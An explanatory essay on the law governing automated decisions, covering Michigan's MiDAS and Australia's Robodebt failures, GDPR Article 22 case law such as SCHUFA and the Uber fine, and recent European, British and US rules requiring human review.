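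Early reports put MiDAS's error rate at 93 per cent. That figure came from the agency's review of 22,427 of 53,633 automated findings, which found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). A state auditor had earlier found that only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld, but people with good cases are probably more likely to appeal. The completed review is better evidence. It covered 62,784 cases, involving 49,910 people, in which no appeal had been made. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 cases that the computer had decided (Michigan Public, 2017).

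Staff had some part in the other 22,589 cases, and they made many mistakes too. The overall reversal rate in MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) implies that the agency reversed a little over 40 per cent of the cases involving staff. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap in reversal rates doesn't measure exactly what staff contributed. Their mistakes are unsurprising, because staff who made fraud findings used the same logic trees as the software. Examiners who had to find fraud whenever a form went unanswered couldn't correct the errors that rule caused.

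Some of the information was also missing. The *Detroit Free Press* obtained records of a major fault in importing data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the agency often accused people without all the information it needed to decide. An examiner might have noticed the gaps by making phone calls.

The agency turned off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. To settle an earlier lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the findings. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (July 2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held four to three that people could seek damages from the state for being deprived of property without due process. The court decided only that the claim could proceed, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

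The officials were more successful in court. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), two of three judges on the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that two agency supervisors were immune from the four remaining plaintiffs' claims. The agency had sent the plaintiffs notices and offered them an appeal before it took any money, and no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was inadequate. The judges didn't decide whether the procedure was constitutional.

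### Australia's averaged debts

Australia's benefits service, Centrelink, ran a larger scheme between 2015 and 2019, known as Robodebt. It compared the income people had reported while receiving benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax figure often covered a whole year. When the two incomes didn't match and the person didn't supply more detail, the system spread the tax figure evenly over the fortnights it covered and calculated a debt from the result.

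Suppose a shop worker earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims benefits until the end of June. She truthfully reports earning nothing while on benefits. If the tax record doesn't show when she worked, averaging her income assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The system then calculates that she was overpaid.

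Centrelink had used data matching for years, but when staff found a mismatch, they normally asked employers or banks for records before raising a debt. Robodebt removed most of that work. The missing check was a search for payslips, which would have shown what the shop worker earned in March. A second person looking at the same average could not have worked that out.

Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. In November 2019, the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken. The Federal Court declared that the decision to demand a debt from her was invalid because the averaged figures could not establish that she owed the money.

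In June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action over Robodebt and found that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million to the refunds. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

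The debts were unlawful because the government had no adequate evidence for them, whatever the true amounts were. Some of the people involved had probably received too much, and an averaged debt could be roughly right by chance, so these totals are not an error rate like Michigan's 85 per cent.

### Scale, speed and the burden of proof

A caseworker who misunderstands a rule makes mistakes only in the files she handles, but the errors in Michigan's and Australia's automated systems affected everyone whose records fitted the pattern. Centrelink went from about 20,000 debt reviews a year to about 20,000 notices a week in late 2016. MiDAS also searched six years back, reaching claims from as early as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. When each accusation takes an hour of staff time, an agency's payroll limits how many people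 it can wrongly accuse, and automation removes both that cost and the limit.

The software also closed cases much faster than the accused could respond. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that the files of one plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, moved from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless said an examiner had decided her case. The letters went to her old address, and she says she learned of the findings only when she tried to claim again in 2017. By then the agency had collected almost $6,000 from her.

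The errors were easier to correct together because so many were identical. Once the agencies accepted that the method was at fault, they could search their records for everyone it had affected. By 2019, Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, although it was still asking for help finding about 500 others (State of Michigan, *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds*, 2019).

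Refunds could not undo everything that had happened in the meantime. Cahoo had filed for bankruptcy more than four months before the agency reconsidered her case. In Australia, the royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. A bank can correct a wrongly refused card payment with a phone call the same afternoon, so it risks much less by letting software act alone. An operator that doesn't consider how hard mistakes are to undo will remove the reviewer too readily.

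Appealing in time didn't always prevent the harm either. Grant Bauserman, one of the plaintiffs in the Michigan Supreme Court case, promptly protested a demand for $19,910. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015 before considering the information he sent. In September it declared its findings "null and void" and later returned the money.

Both systems also shifted work from the agency to the accused person. An accuser normally has to prove fraud, but in Michigan the claimant had to disprove it, within days and often without knowing the details. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose employer paid her every two weeks. She divided each payment in two and reported half as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had earned each week. The totals matched but the weekly figures didn't, and MiDAS recorded fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name,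 and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

Australians had to find payslips from jobs they had left years earlier, even though the government had legal powers to get the same information from employers. People who had moved house, fallen ill or lost touch with a former employer were least able to do this, and the system used the average when they did not reply. Michigan has since returned part of the burden to the state through a law that forbids the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy.

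## When European and British data law forbids a machine to decide alone

Michigan's law binds one agency, while the rule in European data protection law covers companies as well as public bodies. That rule began with a French statute of January 1978, which barred courts from basing any ruling that assessed someone's conduct on a computer-generated profile of their personality. Officials and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The statute also gave people the right to know and dispute the reasoning behind computer output used against them.

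In 1995 a directive extended a version of the rule to the whole European Union. It covered significant decisions based solely on an automated evaluation of, for example, a person's work, creditworthiness or conduct. Each member state wrote the directive into its own law, and Britain did so rather weakly. Under the Data Protection Act 1998, someone who objected to automated decisions had to write to the firm in advance or, within 21 days of hearing about a decision, ask it to reconsider.

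The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Its Article 22 contains the current rule.

### When the rule applies

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on her or "similarly significantly affects" her. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first interpreted the article in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. Under the judgment, the article applies only if three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

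The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly. It relied partly on recital 71, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. The recital gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

A decision does not rest solely on automated processing if a person takes a meaningful part in it. A clerk who confirms every refusal without reading it does not meet that standard. The next section covers what a reviewer has to do.

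A decision has a legal effect if it changes what someone is entitled to, for example by ending a contract or stopping a benefit. Other decisions leave a person's rights unchanged but can hurt her just as much. The baker had no right to the bank's $10,000, but she may lose her business because the bank refused. Smaller harms, such as a declined card payment, are harder to classify.

The GDPR protects people, not companies. Article 22 would therefore cover the baker if she traded in her own name, but not a limited company that applied for the same loan.

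None of these tests depends on accuracy, so Article 22 can still require a human step even when the software predicts defaults better than any loan officer.

### How a firm can still automate

According to the CJEU, Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle. A firm has to comply even if nobody objects, so people no longer have to write to it in advance, as they did under Britain's 1998 Act. A machine may decide alone only if the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person concerned, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

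The word "necessary" has been hard to interpret. Banks lent money for centuries without computers, so on a strict reading a lender never needs an automated decision. Europe's data protection authorities read the word somewhat less strictly in guidelines revised in 2018. They expected a firm to consider less intrusive methods first, but accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to produce a shortlist.

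Under the GDPR, people must be free to refuse consent. An applicant who must either accept an automatic decision or go without a loan has little real choice. A bank that relies on consent may therefore need to keep a loan officer for applicants who refuse.

A firm that uses the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article requires only "suitable measures", but the CJEU concluded from recital 71 that these must include the same three rights. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A machine may base a decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

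The prohibition requires someone to be involved before a refusal takes effect. Under these exceptions, the software can send the refusal at once, and the bank has to provide a person only for applicants who ask for one.

### A score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, the company in the 2023 case, sells banks and other businesses scores that estimate how likely people are to pay what they owe. It does not lend money itself. To score a person, it groups them with others who have similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to predict that person's.

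A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court called OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she believed were wrong. According to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent and described its method in general terms. It would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

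The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in June 2020. OQ challenged the rejection in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU ruled against SCHUFA, holding that calculating a score is an automated decision in itself if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that a "decision" can include the result of a creditworthiness calculation, that SCHUFA's calculation was wholly automated, and that it significantly affected OQ, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". SCHUFA still had a good point if a loan decision has separate parts, as the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue, because it supplied the prediction while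 the bank supplied the judgement and the action.

The court also based its reasoning on the purpose of the rule. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and the firm that makes the decision must provide it. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ this information. The bank might have owed it, but generally could not have provided it because it would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score.

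As a result, SCHUFA needed one of the three exceptions. It had no contract with the people it scored, so it had to rely on their consent or on a law. Germany had a law on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR, and the CJEU left that question to the German judges.

### How strong the reasoning is

The ruling's main strength is that it prevents companies from easily evading the law. Without it, a lender could buy scores from another company and give a clerk formal authority over each loan, but have the clerk follow the score in nearly every case. The seller could then claim that it only made predictions, and the lender could claim that a human made the decisions.

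The evidence for that control was weaker. A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score may be following the score blindly, or it may be reading every file carefully and finding that these applicants are bad risks. Harding and Vasconcelos's model nearly always agreed with bank managers who had never seen its output, so a high rate of agreement can't show whether the score or the bank determines the outcome. A better test would be to change only the score on some files and see whether the bank's answer changed. The CJEU did not need to settle this, because in this kind of case it interprets the law and takes the facts from the national court.

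A score can also decide the outcome for only some applicants, even though SCHUFA calculates it the same way for all of them. For example, a bank might refuse everyone who scores below its cut-off but have a loan officer decide on everyone else.

Genicot welcomes the judgment but raises a related objection. Whether a score is a decision depends on what the buyer later does with it, so the same score could be a decision if one bank relies on it alone and only information if another treats it as one factor among many. The scoring company has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know how its customers, who may include insurers and employers as well as banks, will use the score.

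He considers solving this by treating every credit agency score as a decision. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose consumers' scores for a fair fee and describe the main factors that lowered them, whatever the scores are for. Article 22, however, is a prohibition, so if every score were a decision, an agency would need an exception even to supply a bank whose officers read each file with care. A duty to disclose every score would solve OQ's problem without making such an exception necessary. Under the present rule, an agency could at least ask its customers how they use its scores and write limits into their contracts.

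### Rulings in Austria and Hamburg

Austria's data protection authority applied the SCHUFA judgment in September 2025, in a case that the privacy organisation noyb had helped to bring. A consumer had applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, whose system confirmed the contract and then rejected him about a minute later. According to the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, the authority found that no human had taken part and that the decisive factor was a score from the credit agency KSV1870.

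The authority accepted that the supplier's automatic check was necessary for entering into a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for telling customers too little. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no law that authorised its decision and no consent, so the authority forbade it to calculate and pass on scores about him for use in automated decisions unless he agreed.

The supplier, which turned the customer away, could thus use an exception that was closed to KSV1870, which had only provided the score. This follows from the wording of Article 22, but it makes the exception less useful to the supplier, which may run its check automatically but can't get this consumer's score from KSV1870 for that purpose without his consent. The order covers only his data, though other people could presumably obtain the same order.

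On 30 September 2025 the Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000. Its software had rejected credit card applications without human intervention, and when people asked why, the company sent them standard phrases. According to datenschutz notizen, the authority fined the company for the poor explanations, not for the automation itself.

### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU had explained what such applicants can expect in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. She wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that rating.

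The court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, a bank could tell an applicant that its software would have approved her loan if her debts had been $2,000 lower.

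Such an explanation would help her spot a mistake in her file or improve her chances next time. It would not show whether giving debts so much weight was reasonable, and she might want to contest that too.

The judgment also limits the trade secrecy defence that SCHUFA used against OQ. A firm that considers its method a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the applicant's. Austria had a rule that normally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU found it incompatible with the GDPR.

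This duty to explain applies mainly to automated decisions, so a firm can often avoid it by giving a person a meaningful part in each decision. A lender whose model is hard to explain may keep a loan officer because paying the officer is easier than explaining the model.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000, by far the largest penalty under Article 22 to date, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, its French counterpart. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, had complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. Its decision is dated 17 August 2026 and concerns events between 2018 and 2022.

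Uber's software monitored how people drove and how customers rated them, according to PPC Land's *dutch regulator fines uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. It suspended drivers with low ratings and drivers suspected of fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The Dutch authority found that the software permanently removed some drivers whose ratings stayed low.

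CNIL reports that the authority found no human intervention in these decisions. The decisions affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver could not earn money through Uber. The authority also found that Uber had not properly told drivers when software made the decision, according to Security Affairs' *When the Algorithm Fires You*.

Uber called the fine disproportionate in its reply, which Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently remove such drivers without human review. It also denied the finding about low ratings and said it had never automated permanent deactivations. DutchNews.nl (2026) instead reported Uber as saying that it "no longer" used automated systems alone to remove drivers permanently.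 This would suggest that it once did, although the difference may only reflect a journalist's paraphrase.

Even if Uber is right about permanent removals, the temporary suspensions are still in dispute. Uber says they were short, so the dispute may partly depend on how long someone must be without work before the effect is significant. Several days without fares could be serious for a driver who has to pay rent that week. Uber also pointed out that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason, so it doesn't show how many drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud.

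Uber had contracts with its drivers, whereas the credit agencies had none with the people they scored. Uber could use the contract exception only if automatic suspension was necessary for those contracts, and it would still have had to offer drivers a human review on request. A firm that fears fraud may have good reasons to block an account within seconds, but it can still let the driver talk to a person afterwards.

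Uber has appealed, as the law firm Mills & Reeve confirms in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Courts often reduce or overturn such fines after years of litigation, so neither the amount nor the reasoning is final. The Swiss group PersonalData.io, which helped the drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

### Britain permits more and relies on objections

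Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU. In 2021 a government taskforce recommended abolishing it, arguing that it forced firms to keep a costly manual process alongside an automated one. The taskforce also pointed out that the article offers no protection against a biased or mistaken output once a human has reviewed it. The government instead rewrote the article in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026.

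The Act allows most significant decisions to be fully automated. A firm no longer needs a contract, a specific law or consent. It may rely on its legitimate interests, a general ground that lets it use personal data if its reasons outweigh the person's interests. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data. In every case, the firm must tell people about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask and let them contest the result.

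Credit agencies may gain most from the British rules. KSV1870 failed in Austria because it had no contract, authorising law or consent to rely on, but a British agency in the same position could try to rely on its legitimate interests instead. British courts also don't have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, since the CJEU delivered it after Britain had left the EU.

The change might matter less for Uber. According to Mills & Reeve, the Act would not necessarily have made Uber's treatment of its drivers lawful in Britain, because a firm that relies on legitimate interests must still provide the safeguards.

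The case for the British approach is that people review the decisions someone thinks the machine got wrong. If a bank refuses 10,000 applicants and 300 of them object, its staff can give those 300 files proper attention, whereas an officer who has to approve all 10,000 refusals may barely look at any. Applicants also get their answers sooner.

The weakness is that people have to object. Michigan's agency eventually reversed most of the automated fraud findings that nobody had appealed. A system that informs people properly should do better, but a person who is ill or thinks the computer must be right may still accept a wrong decision. If few people complain, a firm may conclude that its software is working well.

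### The European Commission's proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to many digital laws. The proposal would keep the three exceptions, but the new text would permit firms to make automated decisions if one of them applies, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to such decisions. It would also clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

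The first change, from "forbidden unless" to "allowed only if", could weaken protection even though both wordings logically permit the same decisions. EU courts generally interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and might be less strict about the conditions of a permission. People would also lose an explicit right that they can invoke. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

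The second change would probably matter more in practice. Supporters say it would give firms legal certainty, because a lender now can't be sure that its automatic checks are "necessary" when a loan officer could do the same work. The Austrian authority already accepted such a check from the energy supplier, so for some firms the proposal would only confirm what regulators allow. The Commission maintains that the package will not weaken protection and estimates that it could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though that estimate covers far more than Article 22.

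Critics also worry about the package's combined effect. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. They took four workplace cases in which workers or regulators had succeeded under current law and considered how the changes would have affected them. In one, six Uber drivers had used their right of access to obtain data about how the company's systems treated them. Under the Commission's proposal, an employer could resist such a request by claiming that the worker wanted evidence for a dispute rather than data protection. The study is a thought experiment by a union institute and can't show how courts would rule. Still, a driver who can't get the records may be unable to prove that a machine dismissed him.

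### What the Council kept

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has resisted the first change and kept the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to leave the structure of Article 22 alone. In April, the Council's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) confirmed that its draft preserved the prohibition with its limited exceptions, as several governments had asked.

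The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the draft of 22 June, still contained the Commission's clarification about contracts. Under recital 38, the fact that a human could make the decision does not prevent a firm from automating it. If several automated methods work equally well, the firm should choose the least intrusive one.

With this wording, a firm would compare one machine with another and would not have to consider whether a person could do the work. A bank could then argue that it needs a credit check before it lends and may automate the check simply because it prefers to. Most lenders, insurers and employers deal with people who have a contract with them or want one, so the contract exception could cover much of what the prohibition was meant to prevent. The applicant could still ask for a human to intervene afterwards.

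Some supporters of reform think the Council has been too cautious. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complains that the Council's version of the package "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and gives more power to regulators whose strict readings made reform necessary. He is criticising the package in general, but recitals are indeed weaker than articles. They can guide a court's interpretation of an article but can't override it.

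The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. They have a lot to settle. The *Ranking* by noyb analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy. The part of the package that amends the EU's AI Act passed separately in June and is already in force, but it did not change Article 22. The 2018 text remains the law until Parliament and the Council agree.

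## What the law expects the human reviewer to do

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, but the article doesn't explain what that involves. In their 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and has to consider all the relevant data.

Later laws describe the reviewer's work in more detail, but they differ on when it happens. Some require a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, or to corroborate the machine's result with evidence. Others require only that someone can override the system or that someone reviews a decision after the person affected objects.

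### Approving a decision beforehand

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, which later fined Uber for its automatic suspensions, published draft guidance on meaningful human intervention for consultation. It covers the reviewer, the design of the software, the work process and how all three are managed. Reviewers who are short of time, or whose screens make agreeing much easier than disagreeing, may contribute nothing even if they are well qualified and have formal authority. Organisations therefore have to look at reviewers' working conditions as well as their job descriptions.

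The guidance interprets a rule that has applied since 2018, so it sets no new deadline and carries no penalty of its own. Dutch judges had already taken a similar view. Uber had removed several drivers for suspected fraud after what it described as a review by its staff, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. The court could make that finding only because the drivers sued, and most people never learn how long anyone spent reviewing their file.

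Italy has since adopted a stricter rule for employment in Article 41 of Legislative Decree No. 179, which has applied since 23 October 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Italy’s Legislative Decree No. 179 Addresses AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), employers that use AI systems may not rely solely on automated processing for final decisions about starting, changing or ending someone's employment, disciplinary sanctions or performance assessments. A person with effective and autonomous authority must make the final decision, and any decision that breaches the rule, including a dismissal, is void. The worker can also ask a human to explain how AI affected the decision.

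National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* advises employers to check that the decision-maker can assess the information behind the output, consider the worker's circumstances and depart from the recommendation. The worker's consent does not remove the requirement. The employment lawyer Ettore Di Stefano said in Avvenire's *Intelligenza artificiale e obblighi aziendali* (2026) that a human signature on the algorithm's decision would not be enough, because the company must be able to show who assessed the case and who decided it. These are lawyers' interpretations of a decree only weeks old, and courts may be more lenient.

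The main gap is in recruitment, because Article 41 does not treat searching for and selecting candidates as a final decision, even if the software excludes someone from the next stage. Dagnino, in *Nuove regole per IA e lavoro*, objects that exclusion affects a candidate the same way at any stage. He asks whether an employer could let software eliminate all but the last two candidates and then have a person choose between them on the AI's recommendation.

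He also points out that the decree uses two terms, "final" and "definitive" decision, without clearly distinguishing them. An employer might argue that an automatic warning is not final because a manager decides the last stage of the disciplinary process. The rule binds only employers, whereas other recent Italian measures also covered businesses that hire self-employed workers.

Dagnino thinks the decree adds little to Article 22, which already prohibits most such decisions. The decree's main effect is to close the contract exception for them. That may matter more if the EU makes the exception easier to use, and he sees the decree as a possible barrier against such changes.

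Article 41 might not cover older software. The decree adopts the EU's definition of an AI system, which requires the system to infer how to produce its output. Michigan's benefits system followed fixed logic trees, so an employer using similar software could argue that it isn't using an AI system. The GDPR would still apply, because its rule covers automated processing of any kind.

### Approval as a way out of other duties

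California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology give businesses a reason to have a person approve decisions, though they do not require it. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions: State Requirements And Federal Challenges* (2026) explains that the rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in employment, housing, education, financial services and healthcare. Businesses must tell people about the technology in advance and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Those already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

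A business avoids these duties if someone who meets three requirements takes part in the decision. That person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Someone who understands a credit score but ignores other relevant information does not qualify, nor does a clerk who studies the whole file but cannot approve the loan.

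Earlier drafts of California's rules also covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, for example by supplying a score that was a key factor in it. The state's privacy agency dropped that wording in 2025 after businesses objected. A score can therefore heavily influence a decision without triggering the rules, provided a qualifying reviewer is involved. The business first judges for itself whether its reviewer qualifies, and an applicant who never receives a notice has little reason to question that judgment.

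### Approval by a doctor

Several American states require a clinician to decide before a health insurer can refuse to pay for treatment it considers medically unnecessary. California's SB 1120, which has applied since 1 January 2025, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide whether care is medically necessary after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

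Other states word the rule differently. Nebraska bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for such a denial, while Texas bars automated systems from making one even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial individually, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. A "sole basis" rule lets a doctor give the software's recommendation great weight, but the Arizona wording leaves less room for this.

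These laws do not prevent software from choosing which requests a doctor sees or from placing a proposed refusal at the top of the file. SB 1120 sets no minimum review time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files, a description Cigna disputed. The requirement to consider each patient's history would forbid that practice, but an investigator would need the insurer's computer logs to detect it.

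The state rules don't cover many patients. Large American employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating these plans, so two patients who see the same doctor and have the same insurer's name on their cards can have different rights to have a doctor decide on their coverage.

### Corroborating the result

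According to the National Law Review, California's SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing a broader one. It applies from 1 July 2027.

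The reviewer can corroborate the system's output with supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, samples of work, peer reviews or interviews with witnesses. If he can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also give the worker a written notice stating that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result. The worker can then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

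However, the reviewer may check the output against the same data that produced it, which can reveal an error in the calculation but not an error in the data. Suppose a faulty warehouse scanner misses half of a worker's scans. The software gives her a low score, and when the reviewer opens the scanner log, it supports the score. The account of a colleague who worked beside her that week would be much better evidence.

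Earlier drafts would have prevented this. The California Legislature's April 2026 analysis describes a duty to investigate independently whenever the system's output assisted a decision. By June, the Legislature was considering a version that required the investigation only if the employer relied primarily on the output. The signed law keeps that condition but requires corroboration instead of an investigation. When the bill passed, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, 2026) still described it as requiring human verification whenever employers used a system to assist in these decisions.

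SB 947 does not define "primarily relies". Suppose an employer decides whom to dismiss by giving 40 per cent of the weight to a productivity score, 30 per cent to attendance and 30 per cent to a manager's opinion. The score counts for more than either other factor but for less than half of the total. If "primarily" means more than any other factor, someone must corroborate the result. If it means more than all the other factors together, nobody has to corroborate the result or notify the worker.

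The burden of proof makes the gap somewhat less useful to employers. Once someone shows that the employer used a system in the decision, the employer has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But a worker who receives no notice may not know that a system was used. A union can also waive the law's protections in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects workers against algorithmic discrimination.

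### Being able to override

The EU's AI Act regulates the system more than the individual decision. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. The design must enable the overseer to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. It must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other available information shows it to be wrong.

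Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the work. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system with an override button therefore breaches Article 26 if it forbids its officers to use the button or never teaches them when to use it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Legal 500 gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as credit, employment and benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Dagnino notes that the delay also applies to an employer's duty to tell workers about a high-risk system and to the right to an explanation of a decision based on one. Italy's Article 41 gives workers a similar right more than a year earlier.

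The postponement is likely to reduce the number of systems covered as well as how long the duties apply. Under the Act's transitional rules, most systems already in use when the duties begin must comply only if their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs credit software in 2027 may therefore avoid Article 14 until the software's design changes significantly.

Even then, Article 14 does not generally require anyone to look at a decision before it takes effect. One exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. For a loan, the bank can comply by having a trained officer who could reverse the refusal, whether or not he ever does. If the decision is solely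 automated, the bank also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise how the Act treats automation bias. Article 14 obliges the company that builds the system to make overseers aware of the bias, but much of the cause may lie with the organisation that uses the system. A software company that puts a warning on the screen still can't prevent a bank from giving its officer 400 files a day. Regulators would also find it hard to prove that an officer was unaware of the bias, since someone can know about it and still follow the system's recommendation.

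### Reviewing a decision on appeal

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives people a right to a human review after a decision has gone against them. The right covers decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as lending, housing, education and employment. It applies when an automated system's output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome, even if a person made the original decision. A Colorado lender therefore can't avoid the duty by having an officer sign each refusal, although a business might avoid California's privacy rules that way.

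The lender has 30 days to send the applicant a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the act defines in unusual detail. The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence and may not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the result.

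The requirement for primary evidence goes further than California's corroboration rule. A reviewer who checks a low income figure against the database it came from must also read the applicant's payslips if they are available and relevant. The rule against defaulting to the output is harder to enforce because, as in the SCHUFA case, a high rate of agreement with the machine is weak evidence that reviewers are deferring to it.

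The applicant can have inaccurate personal data corrected, such as a record of a debt she has already repaid, but the act does not require the lender to correct predictions or scores. To dispute a default risk that the software has calculated from accurate records, she would have to ask for a human review.

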